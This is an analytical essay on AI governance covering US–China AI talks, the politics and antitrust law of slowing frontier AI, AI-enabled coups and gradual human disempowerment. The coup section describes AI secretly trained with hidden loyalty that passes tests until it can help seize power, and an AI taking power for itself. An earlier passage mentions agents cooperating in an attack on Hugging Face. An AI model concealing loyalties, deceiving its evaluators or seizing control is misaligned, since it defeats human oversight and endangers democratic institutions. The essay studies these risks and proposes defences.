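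In September, China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led a first round of talks on AI, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Presidents Xi and Trump then agreed to continue the dialogue and create a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The American name for the talks is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the White House used "super intelligence" where the Chinese side wrote "AI", so the talks aren't necessarily about superintelligence in the sense used here.

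Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to run the system. Without domestic reporting, officials contacted through the channel might know no more about an incident than the officials contacting them.

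Chinese negotiators seemed to want the November talks to settle some of this. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the state-media account 玉渊谭天, listed possible subjects: a shared definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

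Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is not yet clear what, if anything, that round settled.

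The summit produced an understanding about military AI, which Bessent announced on American television the next day. VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. The second version would let AI make many smaller decisions by itself, including some that could start a larger fight.

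*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It would be very hard to verify, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless both sides define which decisions people must make. The understanding does go further than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

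None of these commitments limits the training of AI or lets either country inspect the other's chips. Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes talks easier, since a leader who feared falling behind might see them as a trap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that September's modest results may be near the limit of what relations between the two countries allow.

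Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both sides have reasons to treat the restrictions as separate from safety, but they affect verification. Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy because it wants to build its own supply. As China makes more of its own chips, verifying a treaty would depend more on access to Chinese factories and less on sales records in the United States and Taiwan.

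The incident channel could still be a beginning. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, because arms control has usually developed that way. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. The United States could make China an offer in that time, but could hardly negotiate a treaty.

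## Why restraint is politically hard at home

Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first. That wouldn't require a treaty, but American politicians would still have to pass rules that some of the country's richest companies have reasons to oppose.

### Who gains from speed

Suppose a rule would slow AI development for a year. It would cost five companies $40 billion each in lost profits, or $200 billion in total. It would also make a catastrophe slightly less likely, a benefit worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, or $300 billion. The country would be better off, but each company would gain up to $40 billion by defeating the rule, while a citizen who gave up a month's wages to campaign for it would gain at most $1,000 and would almost certainly not affect the result. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise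 more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. People in other countries would be safer too, but they can't vote in American elections.

This problem differs from the lack of trust between rivals. In a stag hunt, each side would stop if it were sure the other would too, so inspectors can help. A company in this example might lobby against the rule even if it were certain that all its competitors would obey it. A law could, however, solve the trust problem between American companies that do want to slow down, because the government could punish any that cheated.

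The people who stand to gain from AI and the people it puts at risk overlap. Many people would benefit from faster cures, and a catastrophe could kill the heads of AI companies along with everyone else. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, many of whom probably own shares in their employers, signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the government to prepare to slow AI down.

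### Money, governments and voters

Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed more than $1.6 trillion to computing power, so a long slowdown could ruin them. They also need investors. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in the summer.

Investors may tolerate a short delay. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced that the company's next model would be at least six weeks late. But one day's trading is weak evidence, especially after a volatile first week on the market, and a year's delay would cost far more.

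AI companies can also reach officials more easily than most citizens can. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that anyone at a leading AI company with a concern "would get a meeting". The companies have money for elections too. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation.

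The government has its own reasons to want speed. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, says Trump's support for AI leaders left other Republicans no room to disagree (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). She also says Republicans have focused on what AI could do for the economy. Officials who want military strength can also argue that any slowdown would help China.

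Amodei proposes combining slower development at home with tighter controls on China's access to chips. This makes restraint easier to defend in Washington, but it also makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept restraint. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article.

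Voters seem to favour caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. But respondents give up nothing by saying this, and they may still choose a candidate because of prices or health care. Parthasarathy thinks the November midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, showed that voters were unhappy about AI. But the elections were fought over many issues, so the results can't show how much AI mattered or which of its dangers people had in mind. She expects the new Congress to focus on national security, on AI that breaks into banks and government systems, and perhaps on data privacy, none of which requires a limit on how fast AI improves.

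### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei and Altman both say they want to slow down, but a contract between their companies to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing a justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. An agreement to develop or release fewer models looks a lot like restricting output.

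Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

| Kind of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | developers promise each other to pause if a model fails safety tests | considerable |
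| Shared auditor | each developer promises an auditor to pause if anyone's model fails | uncertain, but independent and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | the government orders the pause | none |

The two private arrangements that would let companies rely on each other therefore carry more antitrust risk than a promise that any company can drop. A law would be reliable and safe from antitrust claims, but Congress would have to pass it.

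AI companies that coordinate to slow development risk being sued. Nine days after Amodei published his September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI down, potentially harming paying subscribers. Customers who win such cases can receive three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, so a friendly administration in Washington couldn't remove the risk by itself.

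Lawyers disagree about how strong such a case would be. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that existing law protects agreements to do so. Courts have accepted that sports teams must agree on rules, because there would be no games without them. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by an engineers' society that price competition would endanger public safety. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks AI companies have made their position worse by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with later releases as a side effect.

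Antitrust law can also protect safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could similarly use a common safety standard as an excuse to do only the minimum.

The smallest legal change would be guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. In 2014 the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an attack, was unlikely to break the law. But according to Mondaq, that statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

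A larger change would be an act of Congress that protected approved agreements from antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says existing laws on joint research give only partial protection, so new legislation may be important. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He is probably right about sharing test results, but an agreement on pace carries much more legal risk.

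In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that competitors in other industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred that the government regulate AI directly, which would avoid the antitrust problem.

### What the attempts of 2026 require

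None of the 2026 initiatives yet sets a legal limit on how fast AI can improve:

| Initiative | Legally binding? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier letter (July) | no | nothing; it asks the government to help develop tools for pacing |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises (September) | no | outside evaluators with access similar to employees' |
| White House Accord (September) | no | internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards |
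| California's SB 53 (in force since January) | yes | large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that agents could cooperate in ways nobody intended. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that with today's models an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

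Amodei's plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt at a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI made the same commitment. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says evaluators are not getting the full access an employee would have, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg replied to Amodei that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, since customers won't buy a dangerous product. As with other safety work, that incentive applies only to dangers customers can see.

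Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the Accord. On 3 December, their representatives met administration officials and agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The companies will write the standards themselves, and nothing in the timetable limits how fast they develop AI, so the Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. The White House was considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

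California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a trivial sum for a company worth $1 trillion. The law may still help by revealing problems, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply while keeping a separate policy of its own. He worries that a company could meet a reporting requirement without becoming any safer.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a federal law that would go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a model's training or use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Other rules would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable new model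 to help improve later ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. Anthropic's own voluntary trial wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of what he wants the law to require. A company that wanted to slow down without falling behind would ask for a stricter rule than it follows voluntarily, though this may look hypocritical.

Congress already has less ambitious bills to consider. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Senate Democrats say AI will be a top priority when they take control in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and therefore many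 Republican votes. Parthasarathy is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate on safety.

### Whether regulation would serve the companies asking for it

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to make or enforce rules for its benefit. Established companies may welcome expensive rules if newcomers can't afford to follow them. For example, compliance costs of $50 million a year are 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 50% for a start-up that earns $100 million.

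The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The exemption would let the leading companies cooperate while regulation kept out competitors. David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext to build a cartel. This suspicion extends beyond people who want less regulation to some opponents of corporate power on the left. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), for example, calls the exemption request a ruse.

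Anthropic has a lot to gain from limits on AI development. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Strict rules could hit these models especially hard, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have copied it. This lack of control is a real safety problem, but rules that address it could also benefit Anthropic and OpenAI commercially.

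Safety rules also create business for those who check compliance. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it, and would benefit if the law required such checks everywhere.

There is also evidence against regulatory capture. Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory testing and auditing in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller and had no lead to protect. His proposed law would let officials block his own company's models. He opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want protection from lawsuits and a single, lenient national rule.

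We can't tell from who supports Amodei's call whether regulation would favour the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that a few companies would write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. We would expect smaller companies to object if regulation favoured the leaders, but Elon Musk backed the call even though SpaceXAI is not in the lead. Opponents have interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down.

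What the rules contain matters more than either side's motives. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. Rules could exempt small developers, give enforcement to officials who don't depend on the companies, and pay for evaluators through a levy instead of private contracts. Even such rules would impose costs on a challenger as it approached the frontier. Any rule strict enough to slow AI down may unavoidably give incumbents some protection. In some of the models discussed earlier, having fewer competitors would make the race safer, but it would also concentrate power.

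### Preparing without slowing down yet

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that generally favours faster innovation, examined the July letter and proposed a compromise. It found some evidence that companies were getting close to automating AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. As of August, Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which strengthens the case for concern, although the estimate covers only one company.

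IFP wants the government to define in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. If companies crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff from that research to safety work, defences against AI's dangers, or products for customers. Serving customers would bring in revenue, so companies would have less reason to resist this slowdown than a complete halt. Even with the slowdown, AI might still improve much faster than today.

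Until then, IFP recommends measures that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for better incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research on verification, a field in which by some estimates barely 50 people work worldwide. It would give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its stock-market debut. The paper also seeks to avoid creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

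The argument for preparing now is strong because it doesn't depend on knowing how dangerous automated research will be. Without preparation, a frightened government might do nothing useful or adopt something crude, such as the proposed ban on new AI data centres. The ban would slow research, but it would also prevent people from using AI to solve other problems.

The plan leaves the hardest political decision until later. If AI research suddenly sped up, officials might have little time to act, and by then the companies could be richer and the government more dependent on them. Congress could reduce this problem by writing automatic limits into law before anyone knows which company will reach them first. Under the weaker proposal from Fist and colleagues, crossing a threshold would only require officials to consider moving resources away from the dangerous research, so companies could still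 lobby them to let it continue.

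## Aligned AI in the service of a few

Suppose developers solve alignment, so that AI obeys its operators. Those operators might be millions of customers, or a company's directors, a general or a president. A small group with obedient AI might be able to take over a country and keep control of it permanently.

### Why rulers need other people

A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough members got inside to vote down the decree within hours.

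Obedient AI would remove this check. Suppose a plot needs the help of 100 officers, and each has an independent 95% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.6%. If copies of a single AI model did those 100 jobs, they would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that they all go along would be about 95%.

Human officers watch one another because most want to end up on the winning side. This makes a coup a bit like a stag hunt, in which each officer joins if he expects the others to. Plotters can succeed by persuading everyone that they have already won, but a few public refusals can ruin the effect. They also have to persuade a lot of people, which they would not have to do if their forces were obedient machines.

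In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list three groups who might turn an automated army against its own country: foreign enemies, people at the companies that built it, and leaders already in power. They point out that a cyberattack might give the attackers command of such an army, not just disable it.

Wealth could also become concentrated. When an economy grows by 3% a year, a group one year ahead of others on the same growth path is 3% richer than they are. If AI raised growth to 100% a year, the same lead would make the group twice as rich as the others.

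### How AI could help a small group take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the most detailed analysis of this danger. It argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy, and identifies three things that would make this easier.

A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to him personally and follows his orders even when they are illegal. He could do this openly, defending each step as a way to save money or keep up with a rival's army. Once AI did enough of their work, he could reject an election result without needing help from anyone who might object.

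The head of an AI company might also have a system trained to be secretly loyal to him. It would pass its tests and behave normally until it could help him take power, perhaps after an army had adopted it. At present he would need several skilled colleagues to do this, any of whom could report him, but he would need fewer if AI did most of the research. Systems that helped design their successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

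The last is exclusive access to the most capable systems. In the extreme case, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems working out how to seize power. They might design weapons, but also plan a political campaign, write propaganda or look for loopholes in the constitution. A country could therefore lose its democracy before it had automated its army. The plotter might not already hold power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which a hacker or a single engineer tampers with a superintelligence and gains control of it.

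Nobody has tried any of this, and most of it would take AI well beyond today's, so there is no record for estimating how likely it is. Successful coups are very rare in rich, long-established democracies, but one reason is probably that so many people would have to take part, and AI could reduce that need.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to bar their systems from helping with coups, have the systems checked for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's AI, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would affect only that third.

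Most of these measures require little sacrifice compared with slowing AI down, and many would help even if coups turned out to be unlikely. But the leaders they are meant to restrain would have to adopt them. Those leaders are more likely to agree early, before anyone knows who will control the strongest AI.

### Fewer developers or more

Having fewer developers might make the race safer, but it would also concentrate power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, weighs these effects and tentatively concludes that merging all Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good.

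When several companies compete, each has the expertise and the motive to expose the others' misconduct. Each also has to sell good AI cheaply to keep its customers, so people outside the companies can use advanced AI to protect their own interests. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would probably also be closer to the government, because the president could give one project more attention than he could give each of five.

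A single project would end most of the racing between Western companies, but it might not slow the race with China. Pooling computing power could increase the American lead, which would leave more time to be careful near the end. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and Americans who had set up a project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain, because one project should be easier to protect than several, but thieves would try harder to break in.

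Forethought also thinks regulation could limit the harm from Western companies racing each other, so merging them would bring little benefit. That looks optimistic while the United States has no law limiting how fast these companies develop AI.

An international project could do better on both counts. If all the main rivals joined, none would be left to race against, and each member would have a reason to stop the others from taking over. For this to work, important decisions would need the consent of several governments, and each government would need its own engineers to check the AI for hidden loyalties. Such a project would be at least as hard to negotiate as a treaty. The members might also combine against everyone else, and no outside power could then resist them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first company, country or coalition to build artificial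 general intelligence could become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough.

| | Racing | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies | intense, unless a law slows them | lowest, though one government might command them all |
| One national project | little at home, perhaps more abroad | highest, with one project close to one leader |
| International project | least, if all the main rivals join | high, but members can block one another |

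Some invented numbers show why it is hard to choose between several competing companies and a single project. Suppose the companies have a 20% chance of losing control of AI and, if they keep control, a 4% chance of enabling a small group to seize power. For a single project, the figures are 10% and 15%. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then about 77% either way. Better safeguards that cut the single project's 15% to 5% would raise its chance to about 86%, and regulation that cut the companies' 20% to 10% would raise theirs to about the same level. How well people run either arrangement could matter more than which one they choose, and Forethought recommends improving both.

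A single project could, for example, let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and a law could bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would survive once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. Competition between projects is harder to abolish, because no single company can end it alone.

### Who wants a national project

Supporters of a national project usually cite security first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence.

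The project's form would affect how easily outsiders could notice abuse. An article in Lawfare compares the Manhattan Project, which was secret and military, with the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian. Each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, which would be $100 billion today. A public project would be harder to turn against the country, but it would reveal more to rivals.

*Soft nationalization* argues that a full merger is unlikely, partly because the industry has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It expects the government to gain control of the companies gradually instead. Power could then become concentrated in the government even while several companies went on competing, so the number of developers would be a poor guide to who was in charge.

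### Whether the old checks would hold

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting abuse fail.

AI itself could become one of those corrections if developers trained it to obey the law. A general's AI that refused his illegal order would still be aligned, provided the people responsible for the system intended it to refuse. In some ways it would be a better safeguard than a soldier, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family.

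But anyone who could retrain the AI could remove the refusal. A president with a loyal legislature could also change the law first, and many constitutions allow emergency powers. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be the lawful president. The AI would have to choose between them, and if it chose wrongly, every copy might make the same mistake.

Governments may also object to AI that can refuse them. In early 2026, during a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. He reportedly suggested the law would let him force the company to hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. A company's rules for its AI may therefore offer little protection against the state.

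A judge can rule against a president, but someone has to enforce the ruling. Courts and rival agencies would therefore be strongest while people still held enough important jobs for their refusal to cooperate to matter. They would also do better if judges, legislators and opposition parties had AI as good as the president's. Armies usually adopt new technology slowly, which would give these institutions time to prepare. A race between states would shorten that time, because a government afraid of losing a war would want to automate its forces quickly.

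Plotters would also have a selfish reason to hesitate. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust AI to seize power for them, with few people to keep it under control. If the AI were less aligned than they thought, it could easily take power for itself.

### Whether a small group would govern badly

A small group might govern well. If superintelligence raised world output a thousandfold, the group could give everyone ten times today's average income using only 1% of that output. Members who wanted admiration, or a better world for their grandchildren, might gladly do so.

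If several groups shared power, they could also bargain. If one cared mostly about life on Earth and another about settling space, each could get most of what it wanted. This could work even if neither were kind, as long as each could still stop the other from taking everything.

But someone willing to stage a coup to gain this much power is more likely than most people to want power for its own sake. The ruler's wealth wouldn't protect people the ruler hated, since rulers rarely persecute people just to save money. Those people couldn't bargain for safety either if they had nothing to offer, unless someone in the ruling group cared about them. Even a kind ruler could be wrong about what makes a good life, and fewer people would be free to try something else.

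The danger would also last, because someone could misuse obedient AI at any time, whereas loss of control might stop being a serious risk once people knew how to align AI. If each new ruler has a 90% chance of governing decently, the chance that the first seven all do is 48%. A democracy can remove the bad leaders it elects, but a single bad ruler could use AI to prevent anyone from replacing him and might stay in power for life. If AI also greatly extended his life, his subjects couldn't even wait for him to die, as Spaniards did with Franco.

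Rule by a few could turn out well, but relying on that would be a bad plan. The people with the least influence over who took charge would have the most to lose.

### Sharing the gains and the control

The stakes would be lower if the winner had to share its gains. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they pass a very high threshold, perhaps 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. Such a promise costs little at first, because few companies expect to earn that much. Like Tan's proposal to share the prize, it could also weaken the incentive to race.

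The companies' recent offers are more immediate but less firm. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its shareholders approved. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund could, at the board's discretion, receive another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At a valuation of $1.2 trillion, 5% would be worth $60 billion, or about $7 per person worldwide.

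Anthropic will own the fund and has not yet decided who will benefit. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf says the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Fortune (2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That would be a huge donation, but the founders would decide where the money went.

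Sam Altman has suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to an American public fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5% stakes in six companies at about $800 billion. Selling a tenth of the original shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if share prices rose by 10% a year, or roughly $400 a year for each American. Hill and Menke consider this far too little and want a permanent fund like Norway's, which keeps its capital and spends from the returns.

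Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand over half their shares to a public fund, giving Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards. Of these proposals, his is the only one that would share much control. But David Sacks warned that nationalising AI would speed up the fusion of companies and government, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This is a serious objection if the government is the group most likely to seize power. It would be safer for many independent trustees to hold the fund's votes than for a president to be able to direct them.

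| Proposal | Does it share control? | Is anyone bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | no | only a company that signs one |
| Anthropic's fund | no | shareholders must approve; the board decides on later additions |
| Altman's 5% | very little | no |
| Sanders's bill | yes, half the shares | only if Congress passes it |

Public ownership could also weaken regulation, because a government that owned shares in AI companies would lose money by slowing them down. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Altman's and Sanders's plans would mainly benefit Americans, though people everywhere share the danger.

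Even a signed promise to share might fail when it mattered most. A company earning 1% of world output could afford to fight the promise in court for years, and one that controlled the army's AI could ignore the court. It would be safer to transfer shares and votes early, while courts can still enforce the transfer.

Some companies already have bodies meant to restrain their leaders. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. In November 2023, the OpenAI nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. A company whose AI did their work could have let them leave.

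## Whether institutions would still serve people whose work is not needed

Most people have a weaker version of the leverage that OpenAI's employees used, because employers and governments need their work and their taxes. People could lose this leverage even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its operators intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this gradual loss could end in human extinction.

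### The argument, premise by premise

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
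5. When people lose influence over one institution, they lose it faster over the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the second premise, which is hard to test because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people. The sociologist Charles Tilly gave it some historical support by arguing that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed taxes and soldiers. Governments do spend heavily on retired people, most of whom no longer work, but retirees vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to collect one later. Under full automation, people could still vote, but there would no longer be workers paying for pensions.

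| | Why people matter now | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | they do the work and buy most of the products | jobs, management and a growing share of the buying |
| State | they pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and can revolt | the source of revenue, administration and policing |
| Culture | ideas survive only if people adopt them and pass them on | writing, teaching, companionship and much of the audience |

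In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies therefore mostly employ people to make things for people. AI could change this through ordinary competition. A firm that has a person check every decision may lose to one that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, so each firm may do best by automating, regardless of what the others do. This shift could begin before AI can do people's jobs. If people expect a profession to disappear, fewer will train for it, and employers will have more reason to use AI.

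The claims about culture are the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the harm an ideology could do has always been limited, because one that destroyed its followers had nobody left to spread it. They suggest AI systems could remove that limit by spreading an ideology without human believers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people could then easily get other companies' models to imitate it. The example is weak evidence that a culture could continue without people, because it did little harm and depended on people posting the conversations.

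The fifth premise explains why one institution might not protect people from another. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it and advertise to make it popular, as tobacco companies did for decades with cigarettes. More automation then gives them more money to spend on both. Even a sensible remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people depend less on employers but more on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes.

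No single step has to look like a catastrophe. Products get cheaper, courts get faster and petty corruption declines. To stop the process, voters would have to reject a real benefit because of what twenty more like it might lead to.

### Richer but less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could go unnoticed. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 a year. Households receive 60 to spend as they like, and companies and governments direct the other 40. AI then raises output to 1,000, while households' share falls from 60% to 12%. Their income doubles to 120, so most people may feel that things are going well. But companies and governments, which used to direct two-thirds as much as households did, now direct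 more than seven times as much, largely through AI.

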